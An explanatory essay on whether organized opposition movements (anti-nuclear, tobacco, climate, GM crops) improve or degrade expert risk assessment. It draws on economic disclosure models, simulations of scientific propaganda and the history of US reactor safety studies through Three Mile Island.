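# Do organized opposition movements improve or degrade technical risk assessment?

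## Risk assessments, opposition movements and what counts as improvement

A technical risk assessment is an expert estimate of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how uncertain the estimate is. Governments use these estimates to license reactors, approve crops and set limits on chemicals. Experts often make them under pressure from an opposition movement, which is an organized effort by citizens, an industry or both to overturn or discredit the prevailing assessment. Anti-nuclear groups and cigarette manufacturers have both run such efforts. Whether the pressure makes the estimate better or worse than it would otherwise have been is a question about knowledge, separate from whether the movement wanted a good policy. People who argue about these episodes often confuse the two questions.

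### How experts build an estimate

The standard account of the procedure dates from 1983, when a committee of the US National Research Council divided it into four steps in the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*. The committee had cancer-causing chemicals mainly in mind. In hazard identification, the assessor decides whether the substance can cause the harm at all. Dose-response assessment estimates how the frequency of the harm rises with the dose. Exposure assessment works out who receives how much, how often and for how long. Risk characterization then combines these into an overall estimate, with a description of its uncertainty. (For a reactor the steps go by other names, and chains of equipment failure take the place of doses, but the skeleton is much the same.)

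One of the committee's examples shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the choice of mathematical model. Diethylnitrosamine causes tumours in rats. Analysts wanted to know what dose would give cancer to one rat in a million. No experiment can measure this directly, so they fitted models to results at higher doses and extended the curves to lower ones. A "one-hit" model, in which a single molecular event can start a tumour, gave 0.03 parts per billion. A "multistage" model gave 0.04, and a "multihit" model, which requires several events, gave 2.7, ninety times the first figure.

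Now add an invented exposure. Suppose that ten million people take in the chemical at 0.3 parts per billion, and that people respond as rats do. In the one-hit model risk at low doses is proportional to dose, so ten times the one-in-a-million dose means ten cases per million people, or 100 cases in all. In the multihit model 0.3 lies well below the one-in-a-million dose, so the answer is fewer than ten cases. The rats and the exposure are the same in both calculations. (Anyone who looks up the original should know that the committee's gloss on these figures has the direction reversed: a smaller dose for the same risk means that the chemical is *more* dangerous per unit, not less.)

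A bigger experiment probably could not settle which model is right. The largest animal study on record at the time used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%, while regulators often care about risks of one in 100,000. The committee noted that several models fit the animal data about equally well and diverge only at doses lower than anyone has tested. Biological plausibility rules out some models, but not enough to identify the right one.

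The other steps also require judgement. The committee counted 25 decision points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment. Assessors must decide, for example, whether a benign tumour counts the same as a malignant one, and whether a negative study cancels a positive one of the same quality. The choice of method for converting a rat's dose to a human one can change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35. In exposure assessment, assessors must decide whether measurements on a few factory workers represent everyone else, and in the final step, which groups of people to add together.

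The committee kept all this apart from risk management, which means deciding what to do about a risk given costs and values. But it conceded that the separation is imperfect. Where science does not favour one option, an assessor may pick the more cautious one because it is more cautious, and a regulator may see a value decision in a choice the scientist regards as technical. Movements can influence an assessment through these choices. A group that wants a high risk estimate can argue for the one-hit model, the most sensitive strain of rat and the counting of benign tumours, while a group that wants a low estimate can argue the opposite on every point. Each argument may be respectable on its own, yet the resulting estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

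### Movements that raise the estimate and movements that lower it

A risk-raising movement holds that the danger is greater than the official estimate, and a risk-lowering movement holds that it is smaller. The terms do not imply anything about who funds a movement or whether it is right, though in the best-known cases citizens' groups have mostly pushed estimates up and industries have mostly pushed them down.

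Opposition to nuclear power grew from the late 1960s, when citizens' groups and some dissenting scientists challenged the utilities and the agencies that licensed reactors. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, against nearly 25 for coal. The estimate assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. People dispute such tolls, but multiplying both by ten would still leave nuclear power at about 0.3. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, reports that in 2021 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found no science-based evidence that nuclear power does more harm than other sources of electricity.

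Tobacco is a contrasting case. From the mid-1950s, American cigarette manufacturers contested medical research linking smoking to lung cancer. No serious body of experts now doubts the link.

Fossil-fuel companies, allied think tanks and a looser group of independent critics have disputed mainstream estimates of global warming and its harms since about 1990. The National Academies (2025) concluded that the evidence of current and future harm from human-caused greenhouse gases is "beyond scientific dispute".

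Environmental and consumer groups have opposed genetically modified crops, and the seed companies and regulators behind them, since farmers began planting them widely in the 1990s. In a Pew Research Center survey published in January 2015, 88% of scientists belonging to the American Association for the Advancement of Science said genetically modified foods were generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of the US public. The survey covered scientists of all kinds, and respondents were asked about eating the crops, not about their effects on farmland.

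### Five tests of a better assessment

A "better" risk assessment could mean several things. The obvious meaning is accuracy, which is how close the estimate comes to the truth, as far as later evidence reveals it. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an expert gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred accidents and about ten occur, the expert is well calibrated.

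Calibration is hard to check for rare disasters. An estimate of one severe accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation implies about one accident every 25 years in a fleet of 400 reactors. Zero, one or two accidents in that time would all be unsurprising, so decades can pass without anyone learning whether a single estimate of this kind was accurate.

Completeness means that the assessors examined the right hazards. The standard warning is the tsunami that struck the Fukushima plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. The German Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants* noted that the plant's design could not cope with a tsunami of a size that, according to the available literature, occurs about once every 1,000 years. An assessment that omits such a tsunami is incomplete, however careful its calculations about pumps and valves are.

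Speed matters because a correct estimate is of little use if it arrives after the damage. An assessment is open to checking if outsiders can get the data, models and assumptions and rerun the calculation. The rat example does well on openness because anyone can see the three models and dispute the choice among them.

These tests can conflict. A movement that demands a study of every conceivable hazard may make an assessment more complete but delay it by ten years. If a movement's claims are false, it may still force an agency to publish its data, which makes the assessment more open and possibly more accurate later on.

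### Winning the policy without changing the estimate

The United States provided a clear example in 2026. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and that finding was the legal basis for regulating them. In August 2025 the agency proposed to rescind it, relying on a report by five scientists whose views were far from the mainstream and whom the Department of Energy had brought together. Climate scientists objected in detail, and a federal court ruled that the administration had formed the group illegally. On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding anyway. It did so without relying on the science or evaluating it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Climate Brief*. The final rule called the repeal "a matter of statutory interpretation" (quoted in E&E News' *5 highlights in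 EPA's big climate rollback*).

Opponents of the finding got the policy they wanted, at least for now (24 state attorneys general petitioned for reconsideration in April), but the expert estimate of climate harm did not change. If anything, the challenge made the estimate more certain, because the National Academies undertook their 2025 review to inform the EPA's decision and concluded that research had resolved much of what was uncertain in 2009.

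A risk-raising movement was in a similar position in Germany in 2011. Six days after the Fukushima tsunami, the environment ministry ordered its Reactor Safety Commission to review all 17 German plants. The commission reported on 17 May that a tsunami of that kind was practically impossible in Germany, and that the German plants had sturdier power supplies and better flood protection than Fukushima. It also said that two months had been too short to grade all the plants reliably. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the commission did not recommend closing any particular plant. A separate panel, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply (2011), advised phasing out nuclear power within a decade. The government closed the eight oldest reactors at once and scheduled the other nine to close by 2022.

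The German decision was the anti-nuclear movement's greatest victory, but it did not rest on a finding that German reactors were more dangerous than the engineers had thought. That does not make it a mistake. How much risk to accept is a matter of risk management, and a country may reasonably refuse a small chance of a very large accident.

### What would have happened anyway

If the two-month review had uncovered a serious flaw, the anti-nuclear movement would have deserved only part of the credit, because the German government would very likely have ordered some review after Fukushima even without pressure from the movement.

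The same difficulty affects every claim that opponents improved an assessment, because ordinary science also finds errors. In the 24,000-animal study, for example, bladder tumours at first seemed to have a threshold, a dose below which the chemical did no harm. Analysts needed no campaign to replot the data at finer resolution, which showed tumours rising with dose across the whole range, with no threshold. A movement deserves credit for finding errors that reviewers would otherwise have missed. If it only found them sooner, it deserves credit only for the time saved. The harm a movement does should be judged the same way. If experts spend two years answering bad objections, the loss is whatever they would otherwise have done in that time.

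Nobody can observe what would have happened without the movement, so the evidence is always indirect. It helps to establish who raised a point first and whether it was already in the literature, and to make comparisons with hazards that drew no campaign. One comparison comes from Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who judged 31 public warnings about technology from 1948 to 1971 a generation after they were made. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, 18 proved valid and 13 did not. Warnings that began as normal research at a recognized scientific institution turned out true more often than those from government agents or citizen advocacy groups.

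That counts against movements as a source of alarms, but less than it seems to, because advocates whose warnings are mostly false still add something if nobody else would have raised the few true ones. False warnings also do harm. Mazur lists wasted money, needless fear and regulators who lose credibility before the next real hazard.

### The trouble with famous cases

Most arguments about opposition movements rely on a few well-known stories, and how a story became well known affects what it can prove. The European Environment Agency's first collection of "late lessons from early warnings", published in 2001, contained only cases of missed dangers. Its editors had invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

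In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second collection, Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 cases that various writers had called false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. They accepted four as genuine false alarms: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight.

Hansen and Tickner's 4 out of 88 is under 5%, while Mazur's 13 out of 31 is 42%. Much of the gap comes from definitions. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had regulated a suspected risk and scientists later had high confidence that the risk was absent. That excludes the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, because no regulator acted on it, even though it is one of the clearest examples of the public misjudging a risk. Neither percentage measures how often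 opposition movements are wrong.

As a sample, nuclear power, tobacco, climate and modified crops have their own bias. In all four, expert opinion today goes against the movement on the main question. If the officials had been wrong and given way quickly, there would have been no fifty-year dispute to study. Judging these four cases by who was right in the end would therefore be unfair to movements. It is fairer to look at particular errors and delays, and to judge people by the evidence they had at the time.

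### Mill's case for opponents, and the worry about manufactured doubt

The classic argument for welcoming opposition comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes he cannot be mistaken. The opinion may be true, or it may be mostly false but contain part of the truth that the prevailing view lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it come to hold the right view as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it. Applied to risk, this implies that an assessment that has faced determined critics will be sounder than one that has faced only friendly reviewers. Mill also thought that people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers.

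The opposing worry concerns that last condition. Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that someone produces or exaggerates to delay a decision. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some regulated companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if their products came under suspicion. Such critics need not believe what they argue, and they can succeed without being right, because all they want is delay. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner have tried to specify when dissent harms knowledge itself.

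The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Mill argued against silencing people, and one can let a cigarette company speak without giving its consultants' arguments the weight of independent research. The two sides disagree mostly about a factual matter, namely whether the people who must judge between rival experts can tell a real error from a manufactured one, and how long it takes them.

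## When competing advocates reveal the truth and when they hide it

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of that problem, in which a judge without expert knowledge must decide a question using evidence from people who want a particular answer. The judge learns everything in some of these models, but in others becomes nearly certain of something false even though nobody lies. The outcome depends on a few assumptions, most of which one could look for in a real dispute.

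### A sceptical judge and parties who cannot lie

In a hypothetical case, a company has tested a pump for a reactor, and the certified report gives the number of faults, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. The company can show the report to a regulator or withhold it, but it cannot forge one. It wants the regulator to believe that the number is low.

Suppose the regulator treats silence as no information and assumes the average, 5 faults. Then a company with 0 to 4 faults shows its report, because the truth is better than the assumption. The regulator can then infer that a silent company has at least 5 faults, with an average of 7.5. Companies with 5, 6 or 7 faults would now also rather show their reports, so silence must mean 8 to 10. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with 10 faults has nothing to gain by showing its report.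 The regulator can therefore correctly assume the worst of any company that stays silent.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a single biased party may be enough, without any competition, if the judge reasons well about strategy, understands the subject and knows what the party wants.

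Competition between advocates is useful when the regulator is less sophisticated. Suppose the regulator infers nothing from silence and believes the number is 5 until someone proves otherwise. Suppose also that an anti-nuclear group, which wants the number to look high, has a copy of the report. The company shows the report if the true number is below 5, and the group shows it if the number is above 5. If it is exactly 5, the regulator is already right. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarize the general result that everything comes out if, for every possible truth, some party wants it known.

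This is about the most favorable result for opposition movements, but it assumes that nobody can forge a report and that the group has the same report as the company, which in practice it usually doesn't. The one-party version also makes the easily overlooked assumption that the regulator knows the company has a report.

Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the company never ran the test, and that it cannot prove this. It may now be silent because it has nothing to report. The same reasoning then stops early, and companies that found six or more faults keep quiet. The regulator expects a silent company to have about 5.9 faults, the average across those that never ran the test and those hiding their results. The regulator is reasoning correctly, but it cannot tell a company hiding ten faults from one with no report. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed this kind of case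 in 1985, and later modellers often start from it because real judges seldom know exactly what the parties know.

### Why two advocates may dig up more than one neutral investigator

So far we have assumed that the evidence already exists and considered only whether anyone would disclose it. Usually someone has to work to find it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how to pay for that work when the employer cannot see how hard anyone searches and can tie pay only to the final decision.

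In a simple model, an agency tightens a safety limit if it sees only evidence of harm, loosens it if it sees only evidence of safety, and leaves it alone if it sees both or neither. Suppose one neutral investigator gathers the evidence and gets a bonus if the limit changes. Once she has found evidence of harm, looking for evidence of safety is against her interest, because finding it would offset the first discovery and lose her the bonus. If she instead gets the bonus when the limit stays the same, she needn't look for anything. Both bonuses fail because the agency makes the same decision when a thorough investigator finds both kinds of evidence as when an idle one finds neither.

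Using two advocates avoids this problem. One gains if the limit gets tighter and the other if it gets looser, so each has a reason to search for evidence regardless of what the other finds. Dewatripont and Tirole found that two opposed advocates either produce more information than one unbiased agent or cost less to motivate. Kim (2014) extended the analysis to contracts that can also reward the information itself, and still found partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

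I should be said against this that somebody in the model designs the pay.

 

The case for advocates assumes that someone designs their pay, and nobody does that for a citizens' group or an oil company. It also assumes that investigating takes hard work that others can't observe. A university scientist who wants to impress her colleagues has reasons to search that don't depend on what an agency decides, so comparing advocates with an idle investigator probably overstates the advantage of using advocates.

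*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares a judge who hears two opposing parties with a judge who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even when the judge is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company has a 90% chance of having conclusive evidence either way, a campaign group has a 20% chance, and each shows its evidence only if it helps its case. If the product is dangerous, there is an 80% chance that neither side shows anything, because the group has no evidence. If it is safe, there is only a 10% chance, because the company usually has evidence to show. So when neither side shows anything, a judge should put the odds at eight to one that the product is dangerous. The burden of proof belongs on the party that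 is more likely to know. A judge who investigates alone and finds nothing can't infer from this that the product is probably dangerous.

(Part of the advantage is simpler than that. As Gentzkow and Kamenica point out, Shin's two advocates get two independent looks at the facts between them, and the investigator gets one.)

Other models are less favourable to competing advocates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) assumes that each party produces the piece of evidence that most helps its case, so the judge compares two extremes, while a neutral investigator takes an average. The parties know more but the investigator is impartial, so neither system is always better.

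### Honest studies and a biased messenger

Philosophers of science have studied the problem by simulating communities of researchers. In the usual set-up, the researchers choose between two treatments. They know that the old one works half the time, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. It is in fact slightly better. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better, tries whichever treatment looks better, and updates by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Often, but not always, the whole community settles on the better treatment.

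Holman and Bruner, in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, added to a community of researchers one agent who never changes position and whose results favor the wrong conclusion. That single agent kept the community from ever converging on the truth. One remedy they explored was to let researchers choose whom to trust, so they can stop listening to someone whose results are out of line with everyone else's. This works better when studies are large, because a biased result is then harder to pass off as chance.

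The biased agent in that model produces skewed evidence, but Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, showed that a propagandist doesn't need any. They had the tobacco industry in mind, but their model is general. They added policy makers, who start out sceptical of the new treatment, run no studies and listen to some of the scientists. They also added a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and forwards to the policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse. All the studies are honest, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists.

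Under many settings, the scientists became more than 99% confident of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. The propagandist was most effective when the difference between the treatments was small, when each study was small, and when policy makers listened to few scientists. Adding scientists often made matters worse, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from while policy makers still listened to only a few scientists.

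The philosopher Kevin Zollman had shown earlier that a community that takes longer to agree is often more accurate, because it does not settle too soon on the basis of misleading chance results. Weatherall and colleagues found that the same delay can harm the public. When the evidence a propagandist selects outweighs what policy makers hear directly from scientists, each further round of argument moves policy makers further from the truth.

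### Ten trials or a hundred

A propagandist can draw material from chance variation between studies. Suppose a treatment succeeds 60% of the time, while a rival view holds that it succeeds only 40% of the time. If researchers test it in studies of 10 trials each, about 37% of the studies will show five or fewer successes by chance, with an average of about 4.4.

If a reader starts with even odds between the two views and sees only these studies, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% view by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between the number of successes and failures therefore matters. On average, each of these studies has about 1.3 more failures than successes, which multiplies the odds in favour of the 40% view by about 1.7. After ten such studies, the odds are about 180 to 1 in favour of the 40% view, so the reader is more than 99% sure of the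 wrong answer.

Researchers would have had to run about 27 studies to get those ten. A reader who saw all 27 would favour the *right* answer by about three billion to one.

(A study with exactly five successes is neutral between the two views, so a propagandist could leave those out, as the one in Weatherall and colleagues' formulas does. Only about 17% of studies would then qualify, but each would be more damaging, and the total effect would be the same.)

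With 100 trials per study, fewer than 3% of studies fall at or below half. The table compares the two ways of using 1,000 trials.

| | 100 studies of 10 trials | 10 studies of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of studies at or below half | 36.7% | 2.7% |
| Average successes in those studies | 4.4 of 10 | 48.6 of 100 |
| Factor by which each favours the 40% view | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Expected number for the propagandist to share | 37 | 0.27 |

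A misleading large study does more damage than a misleading small one, but the propagandist has a 76% chance of finding none among the ten large studies. Finding ten misleading ones would take about 370 large studies, or 37,000 trials. So a field that spreads its money over many small studies gives material to anyone who wants to misrepresent it, even if its combined results are sound. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that funders should prefer a few very large studies, or that scientists should pool small ones before publishing.

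A propagandist with money can exploit this directly by running its own honest studies and publishing only the convenient ones. When the researchers allowed this in the same paper, the propagandist's best plan was always to make the studies as small as possible. In the 60% example, 1,000 studies of one trial each would yield about 400 failures, and publishing only those could make it look as if the treatment had never worked. But sharing other people's results is cheaper and harder to detect, and the researchers think it is often more effective.

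Industry can also fund scientists who already use a method that tends to give favorable results. Weatherall and colleagues describe a class of heart drugs that did very well in studies that measured irregular heartbeats. Later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs substantially increased them. Companies had funded the heartbeat studies but not the studies of deaths.

Movements that warn of risks can select favorable studies just as effectively. If researchers test a harmless substance 200 times with a method that gives a false alarm one time in twenty, campaigners will have about ten alarming studies to circulate.

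Selective reporting can slow learning even when the selector has no bad intentions. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result from each side in every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, because the results on the true side are stronger on average (in the 60% example, about 7 successes out of 10 against 3.6 on the other side, excluding ties). But they moved much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, and "fair" reporting never did better than picking two results at random.

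One objection is that the policy makers in these simulations follow Bayes' rule but treat a hand-picked set of studies as a random sample. The sceptical regulator in the pump example would ask what was missing. Suppose the reader knows that there were 27 studies and that the propagandist shares only those with five successes or fewer. Then the 17 studies not shared must have had six or more. A reader who takes this into account would favour the truth by about 40 million to one after seeing the same ten studies. The reader can do this without seeing the missing results, given a reliable count of the studies and a correct idea of how the propagandist chose which to share.

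### The conditions that separate the two results

The calculation depends on the reader being a competent judge, which takes more than ordinary intelligence. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to reveal the truth when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though strongly opposed interests can make up for this. Rules of thumb may not help much either. Weatherall and colleagues point to related work in which apparently reasonable ways of discounting unreliable sources left a community permanently polarized.

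Claims must also be verifiable. The pump company's report was proof, but much of what people say about technological risk is not. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who has only firms' recommendations to go on when judging a new technology whose effects would be hard to reverse, such as nuclear power or artificial general intelligence. New entrants always want approval if they would profit from it, so the regulator learns little from their advice. The established firm has something to lose, which makes its advice more credible, but it recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market. As more firms compete, winning becomes less likely and the regulator learns less. For a regulator who cares mainly about avoiding harm, the chance of approval falls towards zero.

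Callander and Li illustrate this with FM radio in the 1930s. The established broadcaster, RCA, warned the US regulator that FM would interfere with AM radio and television. Nobody could test the warning at the time, and the resulting restrictions delayed FM for decades. The model depends on the assumption that firms with nothing to gain stay silent. Without it, the model also allows outcomes in which every firm tells the truth, although Callander and Li think these are unrealistic.

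Penalties for falsehood make it reasonable to assume that nobody forges a report. Penalties for concealment matter too. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) showed that adding an opponent can either increase or reduce disclosure. Suppose that a company risks a fine if it hides evidence. In January 2015, for example, US regulators fined Honda 70 million dollars for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A company that is only just willing to hide its evidence must expect silence to make it look better than it deserves, or the risk of a fine would not be worthwhile. If a second party will also give evidence, the company expects that evidence to move the judge back towards the truth. The company then gains less from silence, so it discloses more.

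When disclosure costs money, in lawyers' fees or trade secrets, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. A company may stay silent and look somewhat worse than it deserves because correcting that impression costs too much. If it expects someone else's evidence to correct part of the impression for free, it has even less reason to pay. Kartik and colleagues found cases in which the judge is worse off for hearing a second party, even one with opposing interests, and they present this as a qualification to Shin's argument for adversarial procedures.

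Whether opponents can expose each other depends on their access to the data. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies, each of which can publish a full test of its own drug or publish nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. If neither company publishes, each sells to 25% of patients. If both publish, each sells to 34%. But if only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, so neither publishes and patients learn nothing. If each company could test the other's drug instead, both would want to reveal what they found. An opposition movement that can obtain an agency's data and rerun its calculations is like a company that can test its rival's drug, while a movement that can only publicize its own studies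 is closer to a company that can test only its own.

Comparable resources help, but they need not be equal. In the ten-trial studies, if a rival forwards all the results that the propagandist leaves out, and everything from both sides reaches the reader, the reader has the complete record and the selection no longer matters. A poorer rival that gets about 19% of its studies through keeps the reader undecided on average, and anything above that tips the balance towards the truth. On a harder question, where the true rate is 55% and the competing hypothesis is 45%, the figure rises to about 44%, so money matters more when the evidence is closer. Demougin and Deffains raise a similar concern about legal procedure in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*: each party's wealth limits what it can investigate under an adversarial procedure, whereas the state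 controls all the spending under an inquisitorial one.

A party with enough money can also bury an inconvenient result under thousands of pages of accurate but useless material, because a real agency has limited staff and a deadline. Gentzkow and Kamenica rule this out by assuming that the judge reads everything without spending time or effort, so the worst a party can do in their model is provide no information.

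## Finding errors in an official estimate: reactor safety in the United States

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran into this problem of volume in January 1972, when it opened a public hearing on reactor safety that lasted a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its own employees sat on the hearing board. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the other participants: the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did the alliance's technical work. (Ford and Kendall led that work, so theirs is a partisan account.)

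### The hearings on emergency core cooling

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. Nobody had tested such a system at full scale, so the AEC relied on computer models. In late 1970 its contractors in Idaho tested a small mock-up, and the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The AEC said the mock-up was too small to represent a real reactor, but in June 1971 it issued interim rules that limited the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal cladding to 2,300°F.

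The UCS published a critique of these rules, and citizens' groups used it to challenge individual plants. In one hearing transcript, held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, a lawyer introduces Daniel Ford of the UCS, who was there to help him cross-examine witnesses. The AEC called the national hearing after a licensing board said it lacked the information to approve new plants.

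Cross-examination there mostly revealed doubts that the government's own engineers already had, and little new physics. Another NRC document records a meeting where Morris Rosen, of the AEC's regulatory staff, had said that the computer codes could not predict what would happen after a large break in a pipe feeding the reactor. He and a colleague, Robert Colmar, had written a memo advising against the interim rules. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge National Laboratory named more than two dozen experts in the AEC and its laboratories who had reservations about the rules. An Idaho manager testified that AEC headquarters restricted what his engineers could report, partly to avoid questions from the public.

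The AEC's outside safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, did not want to take part in the hearing. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), they told the AEC's chairman that the public should receive their advice only as written consensus reports. But the hearing board ordered them to respond to the citizens' groups, and in October the committee's chairman, Siess (1972), submitted sworn written answers.

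The final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and capped how much of the cladding could oxidize, because Oak Ridge experiments had shown that hot, oxidized cladding turns brittle. It also required utilities to assume 20% more leftover heat than the standard figure, and to assume that emergency water injected early in the accident would escape through the break, as it had in Idaho.

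In one sense, the new estimate was less accurate than the old one. From December 1978, engineers simulated large pipe breaks in a small working reactor in Idaho, and the cladding stayed far below 2,200°F. In 1988 the NRC allowed more realistic calculations because research had shown that the 1973 rules overstated temperatures. The critics had been right that nobody had shown the cooling would work, though it probably would have. The hearings made the assessment easier to check and its safety margin explicit.

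The critics did not get the policy they wanted. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records that a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power. Many of the critics' other objections failed too. In a 1971 licensing case, a board rejected 17 of 31 contentions for reasons such as irrelevance and vagueness, and set aside ten more as challenges to the AEC's general rules, including those on core cooling.

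### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

The hearing was about whether one safety system would work, and it produced no estimate of how often reactors would have serious accidents. In 1972 the AEC commissioned one from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of many chains of component failures and add them up, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC safety adviser, was persuaded but uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered.

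The study, also called WASH-1400, combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a system to the broken pumps, valves or wires that could cause it, and supplies the probabilities for the event tree.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years. Either of two pumps can then cool the core, and each pump fails one time in 100. If the core melts, the containment building fails one time in ten. The frequency of a large release is the frequency of the pipe break multiplied by the probability that both pumps fail and by the probability that the containment building then fails.

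The chance that both pumps fail is the difficult part to estimate. It is one in 10,000 if they fail independently and one in 100 if whatever stops one always stops the other. When the study's analysts did not know how closely failures were linked, they often took the geometric mean of the two extremes, here one in 1,000.

| What happens after the pipe breaks | Pumps independent | Geometric mean | Pumps always fail together |
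|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 9,999 | 9,990 | 9,900 |
| Core melts, containment holds | 0.9 | 9 | 90 |
| Core melts, containment fails | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

*Expected events in 100 million reactor-years.*

The pumps and pipes are the same in every column, but the rate of large releases varies by a factor of 100. Engineers call a shared reason for failure a common cause. In March 1975, for example, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment, including systems meant to back each other up.

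The final report, published in October 1975, examined two real plants in detail and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Most melts would kill few people or none. The worst accident it considered, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year, would kill about 3,300 people quickly.

### What the reviewers found

The first serious correction came when a study group from the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, reviewed the 1974 draft. The draft had left out most of the radiation that people would receive over many years from contaminated ground. For one reference accident, it estimated about 300 cancer deaths, while the physicists calculated roughly 10,000. The final report raised its cancer estimates considerably. The physicists also said they had no confidence in the absolute probabilities, although they found no reason for substantial short-term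 concern about reactor accidents.

The UCS and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, also reviewed the draft together. They said it seriously underestimated the hazards, as Gruss (1974) reported in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*. In 1977 the UCS published a longer critique of the final version, attacking its treatment of common causes, its claim to know such small probabilities, and the summary that most journalists and politicians would read.

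The summary's best-known comparison put the chance of 100 reactors killing a thousand people about equal to the chance of a meteorite doing so, but it counted only quick deaths. For the worst accident, the summary also estimated 1,500 cancer deaths *per year*. These would continue for about thirty years and total about 45,000, nearly fourteen times the number of quick deaths. The summary was better suited to persuading the public that reactors were safe than to regulating them. *Safe Enough?*, Wellock's history of efforts to estimate reactor risk, written as the NRC's own historian, describes officials who wanted risk figures for both purposes.

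Congressman Morris Udall held hearings on the study in 1976, and the NRC then appointed a review committee under Harold Lewis, the physicist who had led the American Physical Society's group. Its members included Frank von Hippel, a prominent critic of the study, and a researcher from the utilities' own research institute. The study had claimed that its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five. In September 1978 the committee reported that these error bounds were "greatly understated". It also found the treatment of common-cause failures weak, the report hard to follow, and the summary a poor description of the report's contents.

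But it did not accept the UCS's main conclusion. It could not say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it recommended that the NRC use the method more widely.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It did not withdraw the method or the rest of the study. The UCS deserves some credit because its criticisms helped bring about the review, but physicists working separately made the correction on cancers.

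### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation reached the public.

This was a small leak made worse by human error. The much-criticized Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that the 1972–73 hearings had focused on. Critics and regulators had both spent years on the pipe break, and the Lewis committee had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect the study's finding.

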